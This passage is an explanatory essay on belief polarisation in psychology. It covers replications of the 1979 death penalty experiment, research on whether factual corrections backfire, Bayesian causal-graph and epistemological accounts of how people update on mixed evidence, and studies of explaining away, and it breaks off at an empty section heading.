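Lord and colleagues asked their students how far their views had changed, rather than comparing their answers to the same question before and after the reading. To report a change accurately, a student has to remember their earlier opinion and compare it with their current one. It is easier to infer the change. A student who has just judged one study sound and the other flawed may conclude that their view must have grown stronger. A supporter could choose 6 on a seven-point scale both before and after the experiment and still report a change of +2.

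Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, tested this in four studies with essays on capital punishment and affirmative action. Biased ratings of the essays were common and correlated with the attitude changes that people reported. On capital punishment, the reported changes polarised, more so among people with extreme attitudes, but the researchers found no polarisation when they compared attitudes measured before and after the reading. On affirmative action, even the reported changes did not polarise.

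Miller and colleagues also expected people who reported that their views had strengthened to write especially forceful essays, but their essays were not noticeably more forceful. People who reported that their views had weakened did write relatively weak essays, so reports of change were not meaningless.

According to Guess and Coppock, replications of the 1979 experiment have never found polarisation when they measured attitudes directly. Guess and Coppock cite five such replications, published between 1985 and 2012, including those by Miller and colleagues and by Munro and Ditto. In Munro and Ditto's replication, participants who said they had become more extreme showed no such change on the direct measure.

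Direct measurement also has two weaknesses that make polarisation harder to detect. A supporter who starts at 7 on a seven-point scale cannot go any higher. And because answers are partly a matter of chance, people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a more moderate one the next time. Experimenters who recruit people for their extreme views should therefore expect some drift towards the middle, which could hide a small movement outwards. Taber and Lodge still found polarisation between a first and a second measurement, so the direct method can detect it.

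Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, argue that earlier work treated two patterns of individual change as one. Some people move from a moderate position to an extreme one, which Kuhn and Lao regard as genuine polarisation. Others start out neutral and end up with a moderate opinion, which may only mean that they have worked out what they think. Kuhn and Lao found that genuine polarisation after mixed evidence was "real but infrequent".

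They also present data suggesting that thinking about the issue is what shifts people's views, with or without new evidence. If that is right, some of the movement in these experiments was not a response to the studies people read, and a Bayesian account of how people interpret evidence would not explain that part. Lord and colleagues could not check this because all 48 of their students read the same pair of studies, so there was no comparison group.

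### Varying the evidence at random

Guess and Coppock added the missing comparisons. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept those who clearly supported or opposed the death penalty. According to the later *Errata*, 686 of them took part. Each person read a randomly assigned pair of reports modelled on the original ones. Each report found that the death penalty reduced crime, that it increased crime, or that the data were inconclusive.

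The 118 people who received one report on each side in effect repeated the 1979 experiment, and they answered much as the Stanford students had. Supporters of the death penalty rated the quality of the report in its favour 3.2 points higher than that of the report against it, compared with 3.1 points in 1979. Opponents rated the report against it 2.8 points higher, compared with 1.8 in 1979. Supporters reported a shift of 2.6 points towards the death penalty, and opponents reported a shift of 3.1 points away from it. These shifts are nearly twice the original ones, which Guess and Coppock suggest may be because their participants answered with online sliders.

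In 1979 both camps had at first moved in the direction of each finding, but the online participants hardly did so. After learning only that a study had found a deterrent effect, opponents reported a change of just 0.2 in their belief about deterrence, and supporters reported −0.3 after the opposite finding. The initial shift by both Stanford camps in the same direction may therefore not be very reliable.

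The results change when people who read different combinations of reports are compared on the same seven-point questions. The table gives the estimated effect on belief in deterrence when the evidence becomes one step more or less favourable, for example when a favourable report replaces an inconclusive one.

| Effect on belief in deterrence | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| One step more evidence for deterrence | +0.12 | +0.31 |
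| One step more evidence against deterrence | −0.36 | −0.20 |

All four numbers have the sign that parallel updating predicts, although the supporters' response to favourable evidence is too small to distinguish from zero. Replacing two unfavourable reports with two favourable ones would raise belief in deterrence by about one point in both camps. Each camp responded more to evidence against its view than to evidence for it, perhaps partly because people near one end of a scale have more room to move towards the other.

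Attitudes to the death penalty itself moved less. The same change from two unfavourable reports to two favourable ones would raise support by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents. That is not surprising, since people also support or oppose the death penalty for moral reasons unrelated to deterrence.

The nearest thing to a test of the original claim is a comparison between the mixed pair and two inconclusive reports. If mixed evidence polarises people, it should raise belief in deterrence among supporters and lower it among opponents. In Guess and Coppock's estimates, belief was higher after the mixed pair in both camps, by 0.28 points among supporters and 0.30 among opponents. The gap between the camps was therefore almost the same in both conditions, although the mixed pair could have widened it by a little under half a point, given the margins of error. The camps were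 about 2.6 points apart after reading the mixed pair. Because everyone in this comparison read reports, it would miss any polarisation caused by reading about the topic, whatever the reports contain.

Guess and Coppock ran two other experiments. The first used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016, shortly after a mass shooting at a nightclub in Orlando. Participants saw graphs linking strict gun laws to lower rates of gun deaths and assaults, graphs linking them to higher rates, or no graphs. Neither set had much effect on a combined measure of policy views. On a simple question about whether gun laws should be stricter, the graphs linking strict laws to higher rates reduced support by 7 or 8 percentage points among people who had favoured stricter laws, whereas a backlash would have increased it.

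In the other experiment, 1,169 people watched two videos about the minimum wage and said what it should be. Compared with one video on each side, two videos in favour of an increase raised the preferred wage by $0.60 an hour among opponents of an increase, $1.51 among moderates and $1.40 among supporters. Two videos against an increase lowered it by $0.70, $0.93 and $1.70, respectively.

Across the three experiments, 23 of the 24 main estimates are in the direction of the information. The exception is a tiny effect on the combined gun control measure that is indistinguishable from zero. Guess and Coppock followed people up at least ten days later in the minimum wage and death penalty experiments, and found that the effects had shrunk but not disappeared.

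These results are averages, which can move in one direction while some individuals move in the other. If many people had moved against the average, opinions should have become more spread out, but they did not in the gun control and death penalty experiments. Opinions on the minimum wage did spread out after one of the mixed pairs of videos. This could mean that some people moved the wrong way, but it would also happen if everyone moved the right way by different amounts. Guess and Coppock also accept that people may react differently to evidence during a hostile argument than to a neutral report of a study.

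### Factual corrections

Political scientists have looked for a similar effect in how people respond to corrections. A correction backfires if it strengthens the false belief it was meant to remove. If a correction backfires in one camp while the other accepts it, the two camps update in opposite directions.

The best-known example comes from Nyhan and Reifler (2010). In their experiment, a correction stating that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction made conservatives more confident that such weapons had been found there. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the same reaction on other issues. Their five experiments had more than 10,100 participants and covered 52 issues, many of them politically divisive, and no correction backfired.

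Poynter (2016) reports that an earlier version of the study tested 8,100 people on 36 topics and found that only the correction about Iraqi weapons backfired. A more simply worded version of that correction did not. Whether a correction backfires can apparently depend more on its wording than on how much it threatens a person's political views.

Participants generally moved towards the facts whatever their politics, though ideology had some influence on how readily they accepted a correction. According to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections had a statistically significant effect in the right direction on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

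One exception, cited by Guess and Coppock, is a 2014 experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which correcting misconceptions about vaccines made people who were already wary of vaccines less willing to vaccinate. A second experiment, on flu vaccines, gave the same result. A drop in the intention to vaccinate need not mean that people rejected the correction, because a person can accept that one objection to a vaccine is false while being reminded of others.

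The blog post *Is the "backfire effect" real?* (The Logic of Science, 2026) lists 15 studies from 2013 to 2023 that failed to find a backfire effect, including some attempted replications of earlier positive results. This list of negative findings is not a systematic count, but it is consistent with the results of the two large projects described above. No new replication of the 1979 experiment seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

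Parallel updating is more likely with corrections, because they usually concern a definite fact and leave little room for interpretation. Corrections seldom backfire, which is good evidence that people don't routinely react to unwelcome facts by believing the opposite. It is weaker evidence about how people respond to material that is more open to interpretation, such as near misses at nuclear plants or pairs of studies presented with criticisms of each.

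### How large and how common the effect is

The bias in ratings is large and reliable. In the two death penalty experiments, each camp rated the quality of the study that supported its view 1.8 to 3.2 points higher than that of the opposing study, on a scale from −8 to 8. The result held for American students in the 1970s and for internet users in 2014, and researchers have found the same bias on several other topics.

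Reported polarisation is less general. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty said they had moved apart by a total of about 3 points in 1979 and 6 points in 2014, but Miller and colleagues found no similar shift for affirmative action.

Experiments find little polarisation, if any. Two camps shown the same evidence seldom move in opposite directions on average, and for the classic mixed evidence on the death penalty, the best estimate of how much the gap in beliefs about deterrence widens is about zero. The main contrary evidence comes from Taber and Lodge, whose participants moved apart most if they held strong views to start with. In part of that work, however, people chose what to read, so they did not all see the same evidence. Kuhn and Lao's results also suggest that some individuals become more extreme even when the average does not.

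Neither finding refutes the claim that rational people can polarise, since Jern and colleagues' graphs allow opposite updating without requiring it. But a model that reproduces the final averages from 1979 reproduces the students' own reports of how their beliefs had changed. To match the later experiments too, it would have to let people disagree sharply about which study is better but still mostly move in the same direction when the balance of evidence changes.

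## Causal-graph explanations of the classic experiments

Jern and colleagues try to show that people who reason correctly could have answered as the 1979 students did. They built two models of the death penalty experiment and one of Batson's experiment with the church group. One death penalty model is a plain collider, like the example of Carol's résumé, and the other uses a common cause. The model of Batson's experiment is a triangle, in which the extra variable affects both the hypothesis and the evidence.

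### Experts who may be wrong

In the collider, H is the claim that the death penalty deters murder, V is the claim that most experts believe it does, and D is a study's finding. Jern and colleagues assume that researchers tend to find what they already believe. A study will therefore probably reach the true answer if the experts are right. If they are wrong, their bias offsets the influence of the facts, and both findings are equally likely.

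| Probability that a study supports deterrence | Experts believe in deterrence | Experts doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The death penalty deters murder | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| It does not | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Alice gives deterrence a probability of 0.8, but gives only 0.2 to the experts believing in it. Bob gives deterrence 0.2, and gives 0.8 to the experts believing in it. Both therefore expect the experts to disagree with them. Jern and colleagues support this assumption by citing the false uniqueness effect, a tendency to think that people in other groups don't share one's beliefs.

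| Probability of deterrence | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| After one study that supports deterrence | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| After one study that does not | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| After one study on each side | 0.88 | 0.12 |

A single study moves Alice and Bob in the same direction, because deterrence raises the probability of a supportive finding by 0.4 whatever the experts believe.

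Two conflicting studies do produce a reversal. If the experts are right, the probability that one particular study supports deterrence and the other doesn't is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If they are wrong, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The pair is therefore evidence for deterrence to someone who thinks the probability that the experts doubt deterrence is above 1/2, and evidence against it to someone who thinks that probability is below 1/2. For Alice, the pair has a probability of 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.218 if the death penalty deters and 0.122 if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. For Bob, the two probabilities are swapped.

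Conflicting results are most common when each study is equally likely to go either way, so Alice and Bob both raise their probability that the experts are wrong from 0.68 to 0.86. But Alice thinks the experts doubt deterrence and Bob thinks they believe in it, so each treats the experts' likely mistake as support for their own view.

The result depends heavily on that assumption. If Alice gave a probability of 0.8 to the experts agreeing with her, the same two studies would lower her belief from 0.80 to 0.69. The assumption is less plausible for the students Lord and colleagues studied, who were selected partly by whether they thought the research supported their view. In the model, Alice expects only half of all studies to support deterrence. A supporter as confident as Alice who expected more than 62% to do so would have to think the experts probably agreed with her, and the mixed evidence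 would then make her less confident. However, the students may have had a majority smaller than 62% in mind.

### Very strong and very weak effects

The common-cause model doesn't need any assumption about experts. V is now the strength of the deterrent effect, from 1 (very weak) to 4 (very strong). The death penalty counts as effective if V is 3 or 4. A study reports the true strength with probability 0.7 and each of the other three strengths with probability 0.1.

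| | V = 1 | V = 2 | V = 3 | V = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's prior | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Bob's prior | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of one study reporting 1 and the other 4 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

After the two studies, Alice's probability that the death penalty is effective rises from 0.80 to 0.85 and Bob's falls from 0.20 to 0.15. The studies make the two middle values for the strength of the effect much less likely, so each person's belief depends mostly on the two extremes. Alice initially thought a very strong effect six times as likely as a very weak one, so her odds on an effective death penalty rise from 4:1 to 5.5:1.

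In their earlier conference paper, Jern and colleagues use the same numbers in a more natural example. Two Republicans and two Democrats are standing in an election, and one poll puts the Republican Rogers ahead while another puts the Democrat Daly ahead. Rogers and Daly can't both win, so someone who thinks Rogers has a much better chance than Daly will dismiss the second poll as noise and become more confident of a Republican victory.

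This model fits the death penalty experiment only if the students read the studies as evidence for a very strong and a very weak effect. If they read them as evidence for moderately strong and moderately weak effects (V = 3 and V = 2), the same calculation brings Alice down to 0.71 and Bob up to 0.29. The descriptions the students read, such as higher murder rates in eight of ten pairs of states, don't settle which reading is right.

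In this model, both studies depend only on V, so the evidence has no second cause. The explaining away occurs between rival values of V, as it did between the leaking roof and the leaking pipe.

### Faith under attack

The girls in Batson's study all read the same story, in which church leaders conspired to hide evidence against the divinity of Jesus. Jern and colleagues treat the story as one more challenge to Christians' faith. In their graph, H is the claim that Jesus is the son of God, and V is whether a Christian or a secular worldview is correct. People with a Christian worldview expect the faithful to face challenges. People with a secular worldview think that if Jesus were the son of God, his followers would seldom face any.

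| Worldview | Probability that Jesus is the son of God | Probability of frequent challenges if he is | Probability of frequent challenges if he is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Secular | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.4 |

Alice gives the Christian worldview a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.1, so their probabilities that Jesus is divine are 0.82 and 0.18. After the challenge, Alice's rises to 0.87 and Bob's falls to 0.14. As in the example of the mayor and the auditors, a single disagreement determines both what people believe at the start and how they interpret the evidence, so the model explains why the believers are the ones whose confidence rises.

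However, the evidence in the model is that someone challenged the faith, and the content of the story plays no part. The model could therefore explain why a girl who dismissed the story as an attack would become more fervent, but in Batson's results the believers who became more fervent were those who accepted the story.

Jern and colleagues suggest that similar models could explain most of the other experiments. For Plous's study of a contained nuclear accident, they propose that supporters of nuclear power expect occasional breakdowns even in a safe plant, while opponents regard any breakdown as typical of an unsafe one. The paper gives no probabilities for this model. Munro and Ditto's results are harder to explain because participants diverged in their general attitudes to gay people but not in their beliefs about specific stereotypes, and the graphs represent claims that are true or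 false, not attitudes.

### Predicted and reported changes

Lord and colleagues also recorded how the students' beliefs changed during the experiment. Jern and colleagues compare their two death penalty models with the running total of reported change after each study and its details. They measure the models' changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because research suggests people's sense of uncertainty often follows that scale.

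When the unfavourable study came first, both camps became less convinced of deterrence, and opponents' belief fell further. After both camps had then read the favourable study, only supporters were more convinced than at the start. Both models reproduce this pattern. They also predict its mirror image when the favourable study comes first, which the data do not quite match. Supporters should have become somewhat less convinced after the second, unfavourable study, but their belief in deterrence rose slightly. Jern and colleagues note that Lord and colleagues did not report how much individual answers varied, so it is hard to know whether this discrepancy matters.

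The students' average answers about each study, across both orders, suggest that it does. The last column gives the collider model's predicted changes in log-odds. These are on a different scale from the students' answers, so only the signs and relative sizes are comparable.

| Change in belief in deterrence (supporters / opponents) | After the finding alone | After the details and criticisms | Collider model |
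|---|---|---|---|
| Study that found deterrence | 1.9 / 0.7 | 0.7 / −1.0 | 1.21 / 0.63 |
| Study that found none | −0.9 / −1.6 | 0.7 / −0.8 | −0.63 / −1.21 |

The model describes the answers to the first card very well, but not the answers to the second, where each camp moved further toward its own view after both studies. The models have no variable for a study's methods or for criticisms of the study, so they can't represent what the students had just read.

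In some experiments, only people with strong views moved apart. McHoskey found this for the Kennedy assassination, and Taber, Cann and Kucsova found it across eight political issues. Jern and colleagues accept that their models don't explain this pattern. In the collider, a mild supporter who assigns a probability of 0.6 to deterrence and 0.4 to the experts agreeing still moves up, to 0.64.

The common-cause graph would give the right pattern with different priors. If a mild supporter gives the four strengths probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, the two studies lower her belief from 0.60 to 0.55, while Alice's still rises. These priors don't come from new evidence about the participants, so the improvement in fit is not very impressive.

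### Using a belief twice

Lord and colleagues accepted that the students put more trust in studies that supported their beliefs. They thought it reasonable to be suspicious of a report that contradicts something well established, such as a report of a herbal cure for cancer. The "sin", as they called it, was the second step of biased assimilation, in which the students used their ratings of the studies to strengthen the beliefs that had shaped those ratings.

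They are right that this can be a mistake. Suppose that a study is either sound, in which case it always finds the truth, or worthless, in which case its finding is a coin toss. Readers initially give every study a 50% chance of being sound. A supporter who thinks deterrence is 80% likely to be real reads one study on each side. After reading both, she should give the favourable study a 53% chance of being sound and the unfavourable one 13%. But her belief in deterrence should stay at 80%, because the two studies have likelihood ratios of 3 and 1/3, which cancel out.

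Now suppose she uses her current belief to rate each study as she reads it, and then weighs its finding as if she had held that rating before she saw the finding. Her belief affects the result twice, once through the rating and once as the prior.

| Final belief in deterrence | Supporter, starting at 0.80 | Neutral reader, starting at 0.50 | Opponent, starting at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct update, in either order | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
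| Double counting, favourable study first | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Double counting, unfavourable study first | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.07 |

Double counting makes the supporter and the opponent polarise when neither should have changed their opinion. It also makes the neutral reader's opinion depend on which study came first.

The philosopher Kelly argues in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* that Lord and colleagues were too lenient. If people may discount evidence against any belief they already hold for good reasons, whatever they learn first gains an advantage. Someone who consults two equally reliable authorities could end up agreeing with the one they consulted first, even if they went there first only because the office was closer. Kelly holds that the order in which a person acquires a given body of evidence should not affect what it is reasonable for them to believe.

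Correct updating passes this test, because likelihoods can be multiplied in any order. In the common-cause model, Alice ends at 0.85 whichever study she reads first. She also gives the study that reported a very strong effect an 81% chance of being accurate, and the other study a 13% chance. She has discounted the unfavourable study because of her prior belief and become more confident in that belief, which looks like the error that Lord and colleagues described. But Jern and colleagues point out that a single application of Bayes' rule produces both her new belief and her ratings of the studies. She doesn't feed either back into the calculation.

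She would be making a mistake if she ignored the unfavourable study after concluding that it was probably spurious. Her belief would then rise to 0.96, as if she had read only the favourable study. Jern and colleagues accept that the 1979 students may have become overconfident in this way. The students' biased ratings can't show whether they did, since people would give such ratings with or without making this mistake. To find out, a researcher would need to know how far the students' beliefs should have moved, which depends on priors that Lord and colleagues did not record.

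### Whether the models could fit anything

This raises the suspicion that a modeller with enough freedom to choose the priors could make any answer look rational. The death penalty models do little to remove that suspicion, because they give different reasons for the same behaviour and neither is based on measurements of what the students believed about experts or effect sizes. Jern and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions go beyond the experimental materials and may be wrong. A possible explanation is enough to answer Ross and Anderson, but it is not evidence about how the students reasoned.

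Jern and colleagues also reconstruct a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Holyoak and Simon, in which people judged a lawsuit by a company against an investor who had criticised it on an online bulletin board. Some read that the investor was honest and others that he was dishonest. Those who thought him dishonest tended to reject his position on all six disputed issues, including whether the law should treat a bulletin board like a newspaper or like a telephone call. Holyoak and Simon thought that no normative theory would easily explain that last inference. Jern and colleagues reply that dishonest people tend to say false things, so learning that the investor is dishonest casts doubt on everything he claims. This explanation works if people were relying on his word, but it is less convincing for the legal analogy, which they could have assessed for themselves.

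Still, some patterns of belief change are impossible for any Bayesian, whatever their priors. Jern and colleagues give an example they call "inevitable belief reinforcement", in which a gambler becomes more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin comes up red, black or green. This violates the Reflection principle, because the average of the gambler's possible posteriors would be higher than the prior. The same principle applies to the triangle model. If Alice and Bob had learned that Christians seldom face challenges to their faith, Alice's belief in the divinity of Jesus would have had to fall to 0.76 and Bob's to rise to 0.20. An experimenter could test the model by looking for those changes.

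A Bayesian's final belief also can't depend on the order in which evidence arrives. Jern and colleagues therefore accept that their account does not cover experiments where order matters, though they think models of approximate reasoning might.

The 1979 students' answers to the second card resemble the gambler's, since each camp reported becoming more convinced of its own view whichever finding it read. Participants in a 2014 online replication reported changes in the same directions.

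The comparison is imperfect because the students could have learned from more than the two findings. A supporter who expects strong evidence against deterrence and reads a weak study can reasonably become more confident. But Lord and colleagues varied which method went with which finding across students, so the unfavourable study was not generally the weaker one. For a supporter's belief to rise correctly after either finding, the descriptions of the methods and their flaws would have to be evidence for deterrence by themselves, and for an opponent's belief to fall correctly, the same descriptions would have to be evidence against it.

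It is hard to think of priors that would have this effect. Students seem more likely to have inferred their change of view from their opinion of the studies, since later experiments that measured beliefs directly mostly found no such change. If so, the answers the models fail to reproduce may not describe real changes in belief, and the same may be true of the final averages they do reproduce.

### Unequal scrutiny

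Kelly starts by observing that people examine an unwelcome study more closely than a welcome one, and so find more of its flaws. Edwards and Smith, and Taber and Lodge, found that people also examine unwelcome arguments more closely. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich, whom Kelly quotes, thought the students' criticisms in the death penalty experiment were largely appropriate.

To separate this from dogmatism, Kelly imagines Socrates trying to persuade Cebes that humans have immortal souls. A dogmatic Cebes would reject the argument because he already believes its conclusion is false. A more careful Cebes suspects a flaw for the same reason, and studies the argument until he finds an equivocation he would otherwise have missed. His prior belief led him to look, but he rejects the argument because of the equivocation, which would be just as good a reason for someone who believed in immortal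 souls.

People also search harder for other explanations of unwelcome facts. Suppose a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than its neighbour. A supporter may credit deterrence and stop there, while an opponent looks for another cause and perhaps finds a plausible one. The opponent should then give deterrence less credit, because the strength of evidence for a hypothesis depends partly on what other explanations a person has in mind.

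For example, suppose a favourable study has a likelihood ratio of 3 for a reader who has thought of no other explanation for its result, and 1.5 for a reader who has. For an unfavourable study, the ratios are 1/3 and 2/3. A supporter who scrutinises only the unfavourable study gets a combined ratio of 3 × 2/3 = 2, which raises their confidence from 0.80 to 0.89. An opponent who scrutinises only the favourable study gets 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.5, which lowers their confidence from 0.20 to 0.11.

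This account explains better than the causal graphs do why the camps separated mainly after the second card, which gave them something to scrutinise. But it does not fully explain the answers to that card, because finding flaws in a study, or other explanations for its result, can remove the study's effect but does not usually turn it into evidence for the opposite conclusion.

The two accounts also differ on whether the evidence is shared. In the causal graphs, Alice and Bob have all their hypotheses from the start and see the same data. Kelly's readers also see the same data, but they think of different explanations for it. Kelly counts these explanations as evidence in a broad sense, which includes everything a person is aware of that affects what they are justified in believing. The supporter and the opponent therefore have different evidence, and each may be reasonable given the evidence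 they have. The order in which they read the studies can affect which explanations they think of, but it makes no difference once their total evidence is fixed.

Kelly answers the objection that people should scrutinise both sides equally by pointing out that scientists spend far more effort on anomalies than on results their theories already explain, and nobody thinks this irrational. How long to examine a study is a practical question, like whether there is time before a flight, but how much to believe afterwards depends on the evidence a person has.

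Kelly does require people who know about unequal scrutiny to become less confident in the beliefs that have probably benefited from it. Kelly compares them to someone whose only informant about a man named Leopold passes on every discreditable story and withholds the rest. That person can reasonably think badly of Leopold until they learn what the informant is doing, but should then reconsider. Kelly admits that intuitions are less clear in the case of unequal scrutiny, because the person doing the filtering is also the one forming the belief.

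The defence depends on evidentialism, the view that what people are justified in believing depends only on their evidence. *Evidentialism and belief polarization* (McWilliams, 2021) examines Kelly's conclusion that, given evidentialism, these mechanisms do not undermine the justification for polarised beliefs. Someone who thinks justification also depends on how people gathered their evidence could reject that conclusion. In the abstract of a later talk, *Belief Polarization, Group Polarization, and Bias*, Kelly describes the original argument as relying on the best psychological account then available.

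### Familiar evidence

Benoît and Dubra stay within the standard Bayesian framework but add how people came to hold their beliefs. On their account, believers are the ones who read mixed evidence favourably because similar evidence made them believers in the first place.

They illustrate this with a different second cause in the death penalty debate, a state's reason for adopting the penalty. Some states may adopt it because murders are rising, and others for political reasons unrelated to crime. In their example, the murder rate would have risen without the death penalty in 80% of states of the first kind and 10% of the second. If the death penalty deters, it prevents one in ten of these increases. In a study of two states that adopted it, the murder rate rose in one and fell in the other.

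| Probability of a rise in one particular state and a fall in the other | It deters | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| States adopt it because murders are rising | 0.202 | 0.160 |
| States adopt it for political reasons | 0.082 | 0.090 |

This is a sign reversal, which Benoît and Dubra call equivocal evidence. A fall in murders in one of the two states is encouraging if murders were going to rise in most of these states, but a rise in one of the two is discouraging if murders were going to rise in very few. The sign reverses at a probability of about 0.16 that states adopt the death penalty because murders are rising.

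Two people each start with a 50% probability for deterrence. One thinks there is a 17.1% chance that rising murder rates were the reason for adoption, and the other puts that chance at 1.3%. They then learn of two studies, both with mixed results.

| Probability of deterrence | Person who gives 17.1% | Person who gives 1.3% |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| After the first mixed study | 50.1% | 47.9% |
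| After the second mixed study | 53.0% | 46.2% |

The first study leads people who disagree about why states adopt the death penalty to disagree about whether it deters crime. An experimenter who met them only before the second study would see a believer and a doubter move apart. In a whole population with varying opinions about why states adopt the death penalty, everyone whose belief in deterrence is above 48.5% after the first study moves up after the second, and everyone below 48.5% moves down.

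The second study can separate these two people even without a sign reversal. If it found that murders had risen in both states, that would be evidence against deterrence whatever the reason for adoption. But it would also suggest that states adopt the death penalty when murders are rising, which the first person now associates with deterrence. That person's belief would rise from 50.1% to 50.2%, while the other's would fall to 47.7%. This would not polarise the population, because people with beliefs above 51% or below 47% would all move down.

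The same history could produce the pairing of beliefs that Jern and colleagues had to assume in their collider. Suppose that everyone begins at 0.50 on deterrence, but half put the probability that experts believe in it at 0.2 and the other half put it at 0.8. One pair of conflicting studies moves the first half to 0.64 and the second to 0.36. The believers in deterrence are now the people who think the experts doubt it, and another conflicting pair will drive the halves further apart. It would still be strange for these people to say that the research supported their own view.

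The theory makes predictions that the causal graphs alone do not. Mixed evidence should polarise a population only if it resembles what people have already seen. If the evidence depends on an unfamiliar consideration, people may still disagree about what it shows, but their disagreement won't follow their prior opinions. Polarisation should also be strongest among people with the most extreme views, which would explain the results that Jern and colleagues could not.

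Benoît and Dubra find some support for this in existing experiments, though they caution that these were not designed to test their theory. In one of Plous's studies, people read about a false alarm that put American nuclear forces on alert for three minutes. Most had already heard of the incident. Those who gave more weight to the safeguards having worked became more confident in nuclear deterrence, while those who gave more weight to the system having failed became less confident. However, biased readers might also give more weight to whichever fact helps their side.

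Miller and colleagues' experiments are more useful, because reported attitudes polarised on capital punishment but not on affirmative action. Miller and colleagues had no convincing explanation, but suggested that participants might have been less familiar with detailed arguments about affirmative action, which is the difference Benoît and Dubra's theory requires. Other results are mixed. Munro and Ditto used arguably unfamiliar evidence and found polarisation in one experiment but not in another. Miller and colleagues, and Plous, found the most polarisation among people with strong views, while Kuhn and Lao found no such effect. Theories of motivated reasoning also predict more polarisation among people with strong views, so the results on familiarity distinguish the two explanations better.

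Benoît and Dubra suggest that evidence about the second cause may reduce a disagreement more than further evidence about the disputed claim. If supporters and opponents of the death penalty first came to agree about why states adopt it, the next mixed study should move them in the same direction. That agreement would be much less likely to help if the students were simply protecting their opinions.

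## How well people explain away

Jern and colleagues' models assume that people interpret evidence by considering everything that might have caused it. Psychologists have tested this ability on much simpler problems. In one problem, two machines in separate rooms each toss a coin that has a 20% chance of landing heads, and a light comes on if at least one coin lands heads. A participant sees the light on and estimates the probability that the first coin landed heads (H). The participant then learns that the second coin landed heads (V) and estimates the probability of H again.

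The light comes on 36% of the time and the first coin lands heads 20% of the time, so when the light is on, the participant should put the probability that the first coin landed heads at 0.20/0.36, or about 0.56. Heads on the second coin is enough to turn on the light, so after learning that the second coin landed heads, the participant should return to 0.20. If the second coin had landed tails, the answer should have been 1.

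### When discounting is correct

Psychologists often call a drop like the one from 0.56 to 0.20 discounting. In *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, Fischhoff and Shaklee (1977) found that people who read about a possible second cause still thought the first was just as likely to have influenced an event. People lowered their estimates only if they read that the second cause had definitely influenced it.

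It is hard to tell whether these people made a mistake, because the correct drop depends on what they already believed about the causes. Tešić (2020), in *Explanation and argument*, credits Morris and Larrick (1995) with showing that discounting should usually be greater when the causes are rare. If each coin had a 70% chance of landing heads, the light would raise the probability for the first coin only to 0.77, and learning that the second coin landed heads should lower it by 0.07.

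Discounting should also be smaller if the causes tend to occur together. Suppose each coin still lands heads 20% of the time, but when one does, the other also does with probability q. The probability that the first coin landed heads should be 1/(2 − q) after the light comes on, and q after the participant learns that the second coin landed heads. If the coins are independent, q is 0.2 and the probability drops from 0.56 to 0.20. If q is 0.5, it drops only from 0.67 to 0.50, and if q is 0.8, from 0.83 to 0.80.

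Morris and Larrick's participants discounted less when told that the causes tended to occur together than when told that the causes were independent or tended not to occur together. Morris and Larrick also calculated the correct answers from the participants' own priors, and found that participants still discounted too little. Most other researchers, according to Tešić, neither told people the priors nor asked for them, which makes the size of any shortfall uncertain.

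### Judgements from stated probabilities

In *The propensity interpretation of probability and diagnostic split in explaining away*, Tešić, Liefgreen and Lagnado (2020) dealt with this by stating the priors and asking participants to repeat them. Of the 453 participants, 85% gave both priors correctly. Some reasoned about the coin problem, and others about an electric circuit whose bulb lit if at least one of two randomly drawn balls was copper, or about a dinner party at which Helen would drink wine if Michael or Tom brought some. Between 88% and 95% of participants in each group recognised that the two causes were independent.

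The researchers asked for probabilities and asked whether each new fact raised, lowered or did not change the probability. The table combines the three stories.

| Prior for each cause | Correct answers, before and after learning V | Median answers | Said that learning V lowers the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.56, then 0.20 | 0.50, then 0.20 | 36% |
| 0.50 | 0.67, then 0.50 | 0.50, then 0.50 | 22% |
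| 0.70 | 0.77, then 0.70 | 0.70, then 0.70 | 20% |

The medians in the first row look almost right, but they are misleading because someone who ignored the light and answered 0.20 throughout still gave the correct final answer. Of the 386 people who had repeated the priors correctly, 286 gave the right number after learning about the second cause, but 200 of those 286 had kept to the prior all along. Only 13 of the 386 gave the correct probability for both causes when they knew only that the effect had occurred.

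People did better when they learned that the second cause was absent. Between 67% and 77% of each group then said that the first cause must be present. Most participants had therefore understood the rule connecting the causes to the effect, but had trouble when it left more than one possibility open.

Other researchers have found the same weakness with different questions. The psychologist Bob Rehder described causal systems to people without giving probabilities, then asked them in which of two situations a cause was more likely to be present. Tešić reports that many chose neither, even when one situation included a second cause that should have made the first less likely. In a 2017 study, Rehder and Waldmann gave people a description of the causal system, a table of cases, or both, and found that people explained away too little in all three conditions.

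New experiments of this kind with human participants seem to be rare. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) takes its human answers from Rehder and Waldmann's study and describes the explaining away in them as present but "quite weak". *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) measures how much higher a probability people give one cause when the other is absent than when it is present, and finds a difference of about 0.1. For comparison, the correct difference in the coin problem is 0.8.

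### Judgements from experience

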